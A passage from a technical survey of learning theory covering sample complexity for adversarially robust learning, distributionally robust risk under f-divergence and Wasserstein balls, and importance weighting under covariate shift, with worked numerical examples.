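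This exponential gap remained for seven years. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, found an optimal learner for each class and perturbation set, and conjectured that the VC dimension bounds the complexity measure that determines its sample size. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved the conjecture. His rule draws random subsamples, minimises the adversarial training loss on each, and takes a majority vote. If some member of the class has zero adversarial risk, a sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε is enough, as in ordinary learning.

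Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) independently proved the same result in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* by a short counting argument. For each subset A of the sample, let h_A be a member of the class with no adversarial loss on A. The predictor is the majority vote of all these classifiers. Let q be the number of examples that have some perturbation misclassified by the vote built from the other examples. For each of these q examples, fix one such perturbation and call it the witness.

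If A contains an example, h_A is correct at that example's witness. Among the subsets that omit the example, at least half give a classifier that is wrong at that witness. Averaged over all subsets, h_A is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the q witnesses, so at least 1/16 of the subsets give a classifier that is wrong at q/5 or more of them.

The witnesses are fixed points, so for q > d the class can produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns of errors on them. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must then come from a fraction of at least 1/(16(eq/d)^d) of all subsets. But every subset that produces this pattern omits all the examples where the pattern has an error, and at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets do. Hence

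2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d,

which is false once q exceeds 60d. Since a new example is interchangeable with those in the sample, the expected adversarial risk of the vote is at most 60d/(n + 1). With d = 10, about 6,000 examples bring this down to 0.1.

The proof fixes the perturbations before comparing the classifiers, so it uses only the VC dimension of the original class. An attack on a single classifier can use a perturbation tailored to it, but an attack on the vote needs one perturbation that fools at least half the classifiers. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that a Rademacher bound could replace the counting, with random signs marking which examples each subset omits. This bound depends on the Rademacher average of the original class at the witnesses, which is small, and not on the Rademacher average of the adversarial losses.

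When no member of the class has zero adversarial risk, Hanneke and Shaeiri choose the voting threshold from held-out data. If R* is the lowest adversarial risk in the class, their rule exceeds it by at most a constant times

√( R*(d + ln(1/δ))/n ) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n.

This also matches ordinary learning, but only for the worst distribution. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues had shown that for certain mixtures of two Gaussians in p dimensions, ordinary learning needs only a constant number of examples, while robust learning needs at least order √p/log p.

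Voting remains computationally demanding. The exact vote has 2ⁿ members, and approximating it by sampling takes on the order of d* subsets. Montasser proves that this dependence on d* is unavoidable for learners that can access the class only by minimising adversarial training loss. For some classes, a learner that performs d* − 1 such minimisations has an adversarial risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however large the sample. In ordinary learning, a vote of three empirical risk minimisers is enough. The theorems also assume exact minimisation, which adversarial training only approximates, and Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting would help trained networks.

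Compression bounds have also improved. Cai and colleagues proved that every class of VC dimension d has a scheme that keeps O(d² log² d) examples and a few extra bits. The previous general bound was exponential in d. A multi-agent AI system found the proof. It is not known whether O(d) examples are always enough. The result concerns ordinary classification, and even a robust scheme of this size would give a larger sample bound than voting does. *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2026) shows that every such class has a scheme of size 2^O(d) whose reconstructed predictor belongs to the class. No such result can hold for adversarial loss, because it would give a proper learner for the class of dots.

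### Conditions that restore uniform convergence

Uniform convergence holds again if we restrict the attack or the class. The table gives the order of the sample size needed for a uniform gap of ε.

| Condition | Sample size |
|---|---|
| At most k perturbations per input, VC dimension d | (d log k + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Boundary regions of finite VC dimension | (D log D + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Linear predictors with ‖w‖ ≤ B and ‖x‖ ≤ R, ramp loss with parameter γ | (B²R²/γ² + log(1/δ))/ε² |

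**Finitely many perturbations.** If each input has at most k perturbations, n examples have at most nk perturbed versions, and the class can label these in at most (enk/d)^d ways. The adversarial losses therefore have VC dimension at most of order d log k. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour first obtained the factor k log k in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (2018) by bounding the Rademacher average of a maximum of k functions, and later improved it to log k. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the finite-class lemma bounds the Rademacher average of the losses by 0.063 without an attack and 0.086 with 1,000 perturbations per input.

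Realistic attacks allow far more perturbations. In the CIFAR-10 attack described earlier, each of the 3,072 pixel values can take up to 17 levels, so k can be as large as 17^3,072. The same bound is then about 2.1, which is uninformative because the average can never exceed 1/2. The class of dots shows that proper learners cannot avoid some dependence on log k, but Montasser's vote, which is improper, removes it.

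**Simple boundary regions.** *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) splits the adversarial loss into two parts. A classifier has adversarial loss 1 on an example if it mislabels the unperturbed input, or if the input lies in the classifier's boundary region, where some perturbation changes the prediction. In the table, D is the VC dimension of the class plus that of its boundary regions. Boundary regions don't depend on the true labels, so unlabelled data can help to estimate them. If some member of the class has zero adversarial risk, about d/ε labelled examples are enough, and the boundary regions affect only how many unlabelled examples are needed.

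In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) proved that an attack does not raise the VC dimension of linear classifiers when the perturbation sets are balls in any p-norm. They also showed that for other classes an attack can lower the dimension. In an extreme example from Montasser and colleagues, the class contains every classifier on an infinite domain, and an attack can replace any input with any other. Only the two constant classifiers can then be correct, so the dimension falls from infinity to 1.

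**Limited norms and Lipschitz losses.** Classifiers can have isolated dots because their predictions may jump. Norm limits keep the underlying scores from changing too sharply, and a Lipschitz loss extends this control to the adversarial losses. The linear bound in the table follows from the earlier calculation for ramp losses and holds for any attack strength. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) also uses Rademacher averages and contraction, and finds that making the guarantee hold for a whole range of attacks at once changes only the constants.

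For deep networks, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) assumes uniform convergence of the adversarial loss and acknowledges that the classical results don't imply it. The weight covers described earlier give uniform convergence for norm-bounded networks, but the resulting bounds aren't useful at ordinary sample sizes.

Proper learning can also succeed without uniform convergence if a single member of the class can match a majority vote. The projection number of a class is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for every finite list of members, some member agrees with the majority wherever the minority is less than a fraction 1/k of the list. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that if some member has zero adversarial risk, a proper learner needs a sample of order (kd log k + log(1/δ))/ε. For the class of dots, k is infinite because a vote over many members predicts +1 throughout a family's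 discs, which no single member does.

One can also compare the learner with the best classifier under a slightly stronger attack. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) shows that, with this tolerance, a sample size linear in d, up to logarithms, is enough to learn a predictor that is similar to a member of the class but need not belong to it. The bound also grows with the input dimension, but Montasser's vote removes this dependence.

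## Worst-case risk over nearby distributions

An adversarial attack moves each input separately. Distributionally robust risk instead lets the whole distribution change. It is the largest expected loss over all distributions Q within a distance ρ of the data distribution P:

R_ρ(h) = sup { E_Q ℓ(h(x), y) : the distance between Q and P is at most ρ }.

Worst-case risk over nearby distributions is useful when the test data may differ from the training data in a way that nobody can specify beforehand, for example if a small subgroup becomes more common.

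The choice of distance determines which changes to P are possible. An f-divergence equals E_P f(w), where w = dQ/dP is the density ratio and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. A ball in an f-divergence contains only reweightings of P, so Q can't produce an example that P never produces. The Wasserstein distance W_p(P, Q) is based on moving probability mass to turn P into Q. It is the p-th root of the smallest possible average of the distance moved raised to the power p. A Wasserstein ball can include distributions that produce examples P never does, because the mass can end up anywhere.

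Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained digit classifiers on handwritten images mixed with a few typewritten ones, without marking which were which. With 10% typewritten images, minimising the robust risk over an f-divergence ball reduced the error on typewritten digits from 2.1% to 0.6%. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. Robust training does not always change the solution. In linear regression with a correct model and symmetric, single-peaked noise, the true parameters minimise the ordinary risk and every robust risk.

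Symmetrisation does not apply directly to R_ρ because it requires the expectation of a fixed function under P, so that exchanging two examples changes a single term of a sum. The worst Q depends on h and P, and on a sample the worst-case weight of one example depends on the losses of all the others. Duality solves this by rewriting the supremum over Q as a minimum, over one or two real numbers, of an expression built from ordinary expectations under P. The resulting class is larger, with a function for each combination of a hypothesis and values of those numbers.

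### The average loss over the worst fraction

Suppose Q can be any distribution whose density ratio w is at most 1/α. The robust risk is then the average loss over the worst fraction α of the population, which finance calls the conditional value at risk. For any such w and any number η,

E[wℓ] = η + E[w(ℓ − η)] ≤ η + (1/α) E(ℓ − η)₊,

where t₊ is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. The first step uses the fact that w has mean 1. For continuous losses, equality holds when η is the level that a fraction α of the losses exceed and w equals 1/α above it and 0 below. The worst-fraction risk is therefore

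min over η of { η + (1/α) E(ℓ − η)₊ }.

If losses lie in [0,1], the best η does too. Let η̂ be the best η for h on the sample. Using η̂ in the population formula can only raise its value, so the worst-fraction risk exceeds its sample version by at most

(1/α) [ E(ℓ − η̂)₊ − Ê(ℓ − η̂)₊ ].

This is an ordinary gap between an expectation and a sample average, and symmetrisation bounds it uniformly over h and η. The function t₊ is 1-Lipschitz, so contraction removes it and leaves the Rademacher average of the differences ℓ − η. With s for the average of the random signs, the extra variable contributes the expected maximum of −ηs over η in [0,1], which is at most 1/(2√n). Applying McDiarmid's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every h in H,

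worst-fraction risk ≤ its sample version + (1/α) [ 2 Rad(F) + 1/√n + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ) ].

In the running example of linear predictors with n = 10,000, the bracketed term is 0.042. At α = 0.05 the factor 1/α is 20, so the bound on the gap is 0.84, compared with 0.032 for the ordinary risk. A million examples would reduce the 0.84 bound to 0.084.

The factor 1/α is the largest weight that Q can give to an example. Contraction has to allow for this weight everywhere, although (ℓ − η)₊ is zero for most examples when η is near its best value. For a single hypothesis we can do better. At the best population value of η, the second moment of (ℓ − η)₊ is at most α, so the main term of Bernstein's inequality lets the sample version exceed the true value by about

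(1/α) √(2αx/n) = √(2x/(αn))

with probability at least 1 − e^(−x). The factor is then 1/√α, or about 4.5, as one would expect for an average over the worst 500 of 10,000 examples.

### Cressie–Read divergences and the root outside the expectation

The Cressie–Read divergence of order k > 1 uses

f(t) = (t^k − kt + k − 1)/(k(k − 1)).

The divergence of order 2 is half the usual chi-squared divergence, and the limit k → 1 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Since w has mean 1, the divergence equals (E w^k − 1)/(k(k − 1)). A ball of radius ρ therefore limits the kth moment of the weights rather than their maximum. The bound is E w^k ≤ c^k, where c = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k).

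The derivation for the worst fraction still works if we replace its last step with Hölder's inequality. With k* = k/(k − 1), it gives

R_ρ(h) = min over η of { η + c ( E(ℓ − η)₊^k* )^(1/k*) }.

As k decreases, k* grows, and the formula gives more weight to the largest losses. The worst-fraction risk is the limiting case k* = 1.

Contraction can handle the power inside the expectation, because the power's slope is bounded on a bounded range. The root outside the expectation causes the problem, because its slope is infinite at zero. When the inner expectation is small, an error of Δ in it can become an error of order Δ^(1/k*). For k = 1.5, k* is 3, so an inner error of 0.001 at n = 1,000,000 can become 0.1.

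Duchi and Namkoong avoid this loss by applying concentration to the complete robust risk. On the sample, this risk is the largest value of (1/n) Σ wᵢℓᵢ over weights with mean 1 and (1/n) Σ wᵢ^k ≤ c^k. It is a convex function of the losses, and a change in the vector of losses alters it by at most the Euclidean length of that change times the largest possible ‖w‖/n. This factor is at most c/√n if k ≥ 2 and c n^(−1/k*) if k < 2. Concentration inequalities for convex functions then limit the deviation from the mean, and a separate argument bounds the bias. For one hypothesis with bounded loss, the resulting error is of order

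n^(−1/max(2, k*)), up to logarithms.

For k = 1.5 and a million examples, this is of order 0.01 instead of 0.001.

Duchi and Namkoong also prove that no estimator or learner can improve the exponent. The reason is that a rare event can have a large effect on the robust risk. Suppose a loss of 1 has probability one in a million and all other losses are 0. About 37% of samples of a million examples contain no loss of 1, and these samples look the same as samples from a distribution whose losses are all 0. Yet for k = 1.5 and ρ = 1, the worst Q raises the probability of the rare event to about 0.008.

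The explicit constants are large. For the same k, ρ and n, they give a bound of about 4.2 at 95% confidence for a single hypothesis with losses in [0,1]. The bound also grows without limit as ρ tends to zero, even though the robust risk then approaches the ordinary risk and should become easier to estimate.

Duchi and Namkoong handle a whole class with a single cover in the sup norm. Because the weights average to 1, two losses that differ by at most ε everywhere have robust risks that differ by at most ε. For losses that are Lipschitz in d parameters, the logarithm of the covering number adds a factor of about √(d ln n) to the rate. But this covering number is infinite for the 0–1 losses of thresholds and of many other classes with finite VC dimension. Duchi and Namkoong left open whether Rademacher averages, contraction and localisation could replace the covers.

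Zhou and Liu have since obtained a Rademacher bound for bounded losses. According to *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026), its error includes the Rademacher average of a related class, raised to the power 1/k*, and a term of order n^(−1/(2k*)). The second term shrinks at the slower rate that the root produces and is about 0.1 in the example.

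### Classification error under reweighting

For the 0–1 loss, Aigner-Horev and colleagues avoid the dual formula and get the better rate for every class of finite VC dimension. Suppose a classifier has error p under P. If we replace the weights of any Q by their average on the misclassified examples and their average on the rest, the error under Q stays the same, and by Jensen's inequality the divergence does not increase. The worst Q therefore needs only two weights, and the robust error depends on the classifier only through p. For k = 2 it is

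p + √(2ρp(1 − p)) for p < 1/(1 + 2ρ), and 1 for larger p.

With ρ = 0.5, an ordinary error of 1% becomes a robust error of about 11%, and an error of 0.01% becomes about 1%.

Because the robust error never decreases as p rises, a classifier that minimises the ordinary training error also minimises the robust one. Robust training therefore offers no advantage for the 0–1 loss, and the remaining question is how accurately p must be known. Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that the slope of the map from ordinary to robust error is of order 1 + (ρ/p)^(1/k), so small errors are the most sensitive. They are also the easiest to estimate. For a class of VC dimension d, the uniform gap at error level p is of order √(pd/n) + d/n, up to logarithms. When p is above d/n, multiplying the main term by the robust part of the slope gives

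ρ^(1/k) √(d/n) · p^(1/2 − 1/k).

For k < 2 this is largest at the smallest p, about d/n, where it equals ρ^(1/k)(d/n)^(1/k*). For k > 2 it is largest when p is large, and the rate is √(d/n). The table gives the resulting sample size for a robust excess error of ε, with ρ and the confidence fixed. The middle column is for problems where some classifier in the class makes no errors.

| Divergence | Zero best error | General case |
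|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary learning) | d/ε | d/ε² |
| k = 3 | d/ε^1.5 | d/ε² |
| k = 2 | d/ε² | d/ε² |
| k = 1.5 | d/ε³ | d/ε³ |

These orders are optimal, up to logarithmic factors in the general case. For k = 2, Zhou and Liu's earlier upper bound in the general case was of order d/ε⁴. At d = 10 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that bound gives 100,000 examples, while the new one gives 1,000. The new bounds also reduce to the ordinary ones as ρ tends to zero.

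The Kullback–Leibler case remains open and looks much harder. With ρ = 1, an ordinary error of one in a million can become a robust error of about 9.5%. Keeping the robust error below 5% would require an ordinary error below about 4 × 10^(−11), so the sample size may have to grow exponentially in 1/ε. The method also depends on the 0–1 loss, because the robust risk of a real-valued loss depends on the loss's whole distribution, not just its mean.

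### Wasserstein balls and points outside the sample

Let f be the loss of a hypothesis, as a function of the example z. Suppose Q lies within Wasserstein distance ρ of P, and move each z to a point z′ so that the average of d(z, z′)^p is at most ρ^p. For any λ ≥ 0,

E f(z′) = E[ f(z′) − λd(z, z′)^p ] + λE d(z, z′)^p ≤ E φ_λ(z) + λρ^p,

where the dual loss is

φ_λ(z) = sup over z′ of { f(z′) − λd(z, z′)^p }.

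The number λ sets the penalty for moving probability mass. Under mild conditions, the minimum of E φ_λ(z) + λρ^p over λ equals the Wasserstein robust risk.

The supremum in φ_λ ranges over all possible examples, so a Rademacher average of the original losses on the sample can miss loss values that affect the robust risk. Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, describe a case where the data are uniform on [0,1] but possible examples lie in [0,2]. One hypothesis has loss 1 everywhere, and the other has loss 0 below 1 and loss A from 1 upwards. The Rademacher average on the sample does not depend on A, because the second loss is zero on the data. But for p = 1, moving the mass nearest to 1 onto 1 gives the second hypothesis a robust risk of A√(2ρ), and the gap between this risk and its sample version is also proportional to A.

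Lee and Raginsky therefore use Dudley's entropy integral with covers in the sup norm. They choose this norm because its covers account for losses outside the support of the data and lead easily to a bound on the Rademacher average of the dual losses. If two losses f and g differ by at most ε everywhere, their dual losses also differ by at most ε, by the same argument used earlier to compare two networks at one attacked input. Changing λ by Δ changes the dual loss by at most Δ times the p-th power of the diameter of the space, so a cover of the losses and a grid of λ values together cover the whole dual class.

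The grid has to be finite, so λ needs an upper limit. Staying at z is always possible, so φ_λ(z) ≥ f(z). If f is L-Lipschitz in the example, its robust risk exceeds its ordinary risk by at most Lρ. At the best λ we therefore have λρ^p ≤ Lρ, and so

λ ≤ L/ρ^(p−1).

Let I be the sup-norm entropy integral of the loss class and D the diameter of the space. For losses in [0,1], the robust excess risk of the predictor that minimises the robust training loss is then at most

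48 I/√n + 48 LD^p/(ρ^(p−1)√n) + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

The contribution of λ does not depend on the radius ρ when p = 1, but it grows as ρ shrinks when p = 2. With L = 1, D = 2 and n = 10,000, it is 0.96 for p = 1 and 19 for p = 2 with ρ = 0.1. The entropy integral I is also large in high dimension. For the linear predictors in 1,000 dimensions, the volume bound gives I of about 43, which makes the first term about 21.

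Lee and Raginsky also prove a bound for classes that include very steep losses, provided at least one hypothesis has a loss that grows no faster than a multiple of d(z, z₀)^p from some point z₀. The smallest robust risk in the class is at most the robust risk of this hypothesis. If the original losses are nonnegative, so are the dual losses, and λρ^p is therefore at most the minimiser's robust risk. The resulting term in the bound shrinks as ρ grows, because steep losses are easier to detect and reject over a larger ball.

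For Lipschitz losses and small ρ, we can instead add Lρ to the ordinary gap, as we added the growth of the loss for adversarial risk. In the running example with ρ = 0.1, the sum is 0.132, whereas the covering bound gets that small only with hundreds of millions of examples.

For some linear problems the extra term disappears. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, gives the conditions for p = 1. If the examples can move without limit and each loss reaches its largest slope far from the origin, the robust risk is exactly

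E f + ρ · (Lipschitz constant of f)

under every distribution. Hinge loss with a linear predictor satisfies these conditions when only the inputs can move, and its Lipschitz constant in the input is ‖w‖. The penalty ρ‖w‖ therefore cancels from the gap, as the shift of the margins did for adversarial risk. For weights and data in the unit ball and n = 10,000, the robust gap is at most 0.044 for every ρ.

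### Using a small ball to bound the ordinary risk

Gao instead uses Wasserstein balls whose radius ρₙ shrinks as the sample grows, and aims to make the robust training loss an upper bound on the ordinary risk of every hypothesis. Gao shows that a radius of order 1/√n can be enough, even though such a ball around the sample usually does not contain P. A ball large enough to contain P would also guarantee the bound, but as we saw, the distance between P and the sample typically shrinks only like n^(−1/d), so the radius would be of order 0.25 for a million examples in ten dimensions.

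The argument assumes a transportation-information inequality, which requires for some constant τ and every distribution Q that

W_p(Q, P) ≤ √( τ · KL(Q‖P) ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For p = 1, this is equivalent to sub-Gaussian tails, and every distribution on a bounded set satisfies it. The condition for p = 2 is stronger, but it holds for strongly log-concave distributions, for example.

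To see why this helps, consider a loss with Lipschitz constant V. A sample from P looks like a sample from Q with probability of roughly exp(−n KL(Q‖P)). If the mean loss under Q differs from the mean under P by ε, the two distributions must be at least ε/V apart, so KL(Q‖P) is at least ε²/(τV²). With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), the ordinary risk of this one hypothesis therefore exceeds its empirical risk by at most

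V √(τt/n).

This is the same as the Wasserstein penalty for a ball of radius √(τt/n), when that penalty reaches ρV.

Using a cover to extend the bound to all hypotheses in a d-parameter class raises the radius to order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. Localisation can remove the dependence on d. Gao localises by the Lipschitz constant of the loss instead of its second moment. Suppose the functions with Lipschitz constant at most √r have a Rademacher average of at most ψ(r), where ψ is sub-root with fixed point r*. Since ψ(r) ≤ √(r r*) for r ≥ r*, a function with Lipschitz constant V has a gap of order V√r*. This gap is again proportional to V, so a Wasserstein penalty with a radius of order √r* can absorb it. The proof divides the class into slices by Lipschitz constant, which adds only a logarithmic factor to the failure probability.

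For linear predictors on inputs of norm at most 1, limiting the Lipschitz constant to √r limits ‖w‖ to √r. The localised average is then at most √(r/n), and r* = 1/n in every dimension. With a 1-Lipschitz loss, n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, Gao's constants bound the excess of the ordinary risk over the empirical risk by

0.18 ‖w‖ + 0.0006.

In 1,000 dimensions, the covering version has a coefficient of about 2.8 instead of 0.18. The ordinary Rademacher bound is 0.032 for all weights in the unit ball, so Gao's bound is smaller only when ‖w‖ is below about 0.18. But Gao's bound does not require a bounded loss, and it adapts to the norm of each predictor.

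For p = 2, the root mean square length of the loss's gradient replaces the loss's Lipschitz constant. It can be much smaller than that constant when the loss is steep only in places, but the proof also requires the gradients to be Lipschitz. In both cases the guarantee concerns the ordinary risk under P. It does not bound the robust risk over a fixed ball around P, which matters if the test distribution may change.

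### Other transport costs, and moving combined with reweighting

Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, keep the ball fixed and allow more general costs for moving an example. In their main case, the cost is zero for moving an input by up to δ and ψ(t) for moving it a further distance t, while labels stay fixed. Setting ψ(t) to infinity for all t > 0 recovers pointwise attacks. If ψ is finite, an attack can move an input beyond δ when doing so is especially effective. Earlier experiments found that training with such costs improves robustness.

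As in the Wasserstein case, the proof must control the dual loss for every price λ, and λ has no upper limit in advance. Birrell and Shen show that for losses with Lipschitz constant L in the input, the dual loss differs from the ordinary adversarial loss by at most

λψ*(L/λ), where ψ*(s) = sup over t ≥ 0 of { st − ψ(t) }.

For a quadratic penalty ψ(t) = t², the dual loss is within L²/(4λ) of the adversarial loss. With L = 1, the gap is below 0.01 for all λ above 25, so a cover needs to treat only smaller λ in detail. This limit on λ does not depend on the size of the ball, whereas Lee and Raginsky's limit grows as the ball shrinks when p > 1. Birrell and Shen report that their bounds behave better for small balls even for ordinary Wasserstein distances.

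Their theorem bounds the difference between the lowest robust risk in the class and the lowest robust training loss. If losses lie between 0 and β, the difference in either direction exceeds a complexity term by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²/β²). The complexity term tends to zero under suitable conditions on the class. They also show that the hypothesis with the lowest robust training loss is nearly optimal for the population.

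Another result combines transport with an f-divergence. The distance from P to Q is the smallest total cost of first reweighting P and then moving the reweighted mass to Q. The dual formula applies the convex conjugate of f to the transport dual loss, so training generates attacked examples and gives more weight to the most damaging ones. The guarantee covers only classification, and its failure probability includes a term for each class that is larger for rarer classes. Birrell and Shen describe this as the first statistical analysis of balls defined by such a combined distance.

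### Localising the dual loss

Covers of the parameters and the dual variables usually give an error of order √(d/n) for a hypothesis with d parameters. When the problem has enough curvature, localisation can improve this to d/n, as it does for the ordinary risk.

For the worst fraction, minimising the robust training loss over hypotheses means minimising the sample average of

g(z) = η + (1/α)(ℓ(z) − η)₊

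over the parameters and η together. This is ordinary empirical risk minimisation with one extra parameter, and its excess risk is at least the excess robust risk of the hypothesis. Write u for the parameters and η, and u* for their best values. Suppose that g is L-Lipschitz in u and that its expectation is at least μ‖u − u*‖² above the minimum. A solution with excess risk e then lies within √(e/μ) of u*, and the localisation argument for ordinary losses gives, up to constants,

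e ≤ (L²/μ)(d + 1)/n.

For d = 100 and n = 1,000,000, the rate falls from about 0.01 to 0.0001 before constants.

The expected dual loss must be curved in η as well as in the parameters. For a fixed hypothesis, its second derivative in η is the density of the losses at η, divided by α. If few losses lie near the best η, that η is hard to estimate from the sample and this argument gives a weak bound. But if the losses are uniform on [0,1], moving η a short distance t from its best value raises the expected dual loss by t²/(2α), while the variance of the change is about (1 − α)t²/α. The constant B in the variance condition is then about 2(1 − α) for this direction, so it stays below 2 however small α is.

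The same approach works for Cressie–Read balls if we keep a second dual variable, λ, instead of minimising it out. The dual loss is then λf*((ℓ − η)/λ) + λρ + η, where f* is the convex conjugate of f, and the root outside the expectation disappears. But the slope of this function in ℓ is

( 1 + (k − 1)(ℓ − η)/λ )₊^(1/(k−1)),

which is the weight of the example under the worst distribution when η and λ take their best values. The slope has no limit as λ approaches zero. A bounded Lipschitz constant therefore requires λ to stay away from zero, in addition to the curvature condition.

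Duchi and Namkoong's large-sample theory leads to a similar conclusion. For a fixed distribution, they assume a unique minimiser, positive curvature in the parameters and both dual variables, and enough finite moments. The estimated parameters then have errors of order 1/√n for every k > 1. Because the robust risk is smooth around its minimum, the excess risk is then of order 1/n. The slower lower bound for k < 2 still holds, since its proof uses a different distribution at each sample size, and the rare loss becomes less likely as n grows. Duchi and Namkoong leave open whether a proof that works directly with the supremum over Q could remove the conditions on the dual variables.

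## Testing on a different distribution: importance weights and their cost

A ball around the training distribution guards against changes that nobody can specify, but often we know something about the test distribution. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic model trained elsewhere can supply images of its own patients, even if they are unlabelled. The labelled examples then come from a training distribution P, and we want to bound the risk R_Q(h) under a particular test distribution Q.

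### Regions that the training data miss

Suppose the inputs fall into two regions, left and right. Every label is 1, and the class contains four classifiers, one for each choice of labels on the two regions. All the training inputs come from the left, but half of the test inputs lie on the right. The classifier that predicts 1 on the left and −1 on the right makes no training errors, yet its risk under Q is 0.5.

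On 10,000 training points, the class produces only two labellings, and its Rademacher average is about 0.008. The uniform guarantee under P is therefore tight and correct, but it does not depend on the classifiers' predictions on the right. More data from P would not help. Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, note that if P and Q have no inputs in common, the task is impossible even when both densities are known exactly.

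### Weighting the losses

We can correct for the shift if P visits every region that Q visits, so that Q has a density relative to P. We also assume covariate shift, which means that the inputs have different distributions under P and Q, but the label has the same distribution given the input. The importance weight w(x) is the density of Q at x divided by the density of P, and for every hypothesis

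R_Q(h) = E_P[ w(x) ℓ(h(x), y) ].

The weighted average of the training losses is therefore an unbiased estimate of R_Q(h), and symmetrisation applies to the weighted losses as it does to any others. If the loss is L-Lipschitz in the prediction, the weighted loss of example i has Lipschitz constant L w(xᵢ). The contraction inequality allows each example its own constant, so for linear predictors of norm at most B, on inputs of norm at most R, the Rademacher average of the weighted losses is at most

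(LB/n) √( Σ w(xᵢ)² ‖xᵢ‖² ), and in expectation at most LBR √(E w²)/√n.

Here E w² is the second moment of the weights under P. Suppose that 1% of the training inputs now lie on the right, while half of the test inputs still do. The weights are 50 on the right and about 0.5 on the left, so E w² is about 25. With L = B = R = 1 and n = 10,000, the average is at most 0.05, the same bound as for 400 unweighted examples.

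The ratio n/E w² is the effective sample size. Here, about 100 training examples lie on the right, and we estimate half of the risk from them. Half of an average over 100 examples has the same variance as a full average over 400.

Using the largest weight, W = 50, for every example would give 0.5 instead of 0.05. The second moment of the weights is at most W, because E_P w² = E_Q w, so using a separate constant for each example replaces a factor of W with one of at most √W.

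People often estimate the effective sample size from the observed weights, as (Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ². This estimate can be far too high when the true effective sample size is small. If only one training input in 10,000 comes from the right, the true effective sample size is 4. But 37% of samples contain no such input, so all their weights are equal and the estimate is 10,000.

### Large weights and the concentration step

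Replacing one data point can now change the weighted empirical risk by up to W/n, so McDiarmid's confidence term is W times the usual one, or 0.61 in the example. Talagrand's inequality gives a smaller term because it uses the variance of the weighted losses, which is at most E w² for losses in [0,1]. The table gives the resulting 95% confidence bounds on how far the risk under Q can exceed the weighted empirical risk.

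| Contraction uses | Concentration inequality | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | McDiarmid | 1.61 |
| Second moment | McDiarmid | 0.71 |
| Second moment | Talagrand | 0.25 |

Talagrand's inequality, in the form given earlier, still contains terms with W, the largest weight. If the weights have no upper limit, we can truncate them by replacing w with min(w, τ). This lowers the weighted risk by at most E w²/(4τ), because w − τ ≤ w²/(4τ). For τ = √(n E w²), this bias is at most a quarter of √(E w²/n), which is 0.0125 if E w² = 25 and n = 10,000. The terms with W, which τ now replaces, are also of order √(E w²/n).

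Unbounded weights can push the average weighted loss far above its mean, the risk, more easily than far below it. Because weighted losses are never negative, the risk of a fixed hypothesis exceeds the weighted average by t or more with probability at most exp(−nt²/(2 E w²)), whatever the largest weight. But one example with an enormous weight can raise the average enough to make training reject a good hypothesis. A two-sided guarantee with a confidence term of the usual form therefore needs bounded or truncated weights.

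Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, prove a bound that requires only a finite second moment. If the losses have pseudo-dimension d (a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions), then with probability at least 1 − δ every hypothesis has a risk under Q of at most its weighted empirical risk plus

2^(5/4) √(E w²) · ( (d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ))/n )^(3/8).

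The exponent 3/8 makes the added term shrink more slowly than the usual 1/√n. For d = 10 and E w² = 25, the term is about 2.0 at n = 10,000 and 0.42 at n = 1,000,000. Cortes and colleagues say that a more precise but less readable version converges faster. *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (2013) gives full proofs of the underlying bounds for unbounded losses, after finding apparent errors in Vapnik's proofs.

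The dependence on E w² cannot be removed in general. If some hypothesis has loss 1 everywhere and the weights are bounded and not too uneven, Cortes and colleagues show that the largest gap is at least √((E w² − 1)/(4n)) with a fixed positive probability. In the example, this lower bound is 0.024.

The second moment can also be infinite in simple problems. If the inputs are Gaussian under both distributions, it is finite only when the training standard deviation is more than 0.71 times the test standard deviation. For example, if both means are zero and the standard deviations are 1 in training and 10 in testing, a training point at zero has weight 0.1, while the most extreme of 10,000 training points often has a weight in the hundreds.

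Cortes and colleagues tested importance weighting on a two-dimensional classification problem with mixtures of Gaussians. When the ratio of training to test standard deviation was 0.75, the weighted learner's error fell quickly as the sample grew. When the ratio was 0.3, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples. Truncating the weights does not always help, because capping the largest 1% made the results worse at the ratio of 0.75.

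### Measuring the distance between the distributions

Weights do not exist when Q visits regions that P misses. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, instead add a penalty for the difference between the distributions. They define the discrepancy as

disc(P, Q) = max over h, h′ in H of | E_P ℓ(h(x), h′(x)) − E_Q ℓ(h(x), h′(x)) |.

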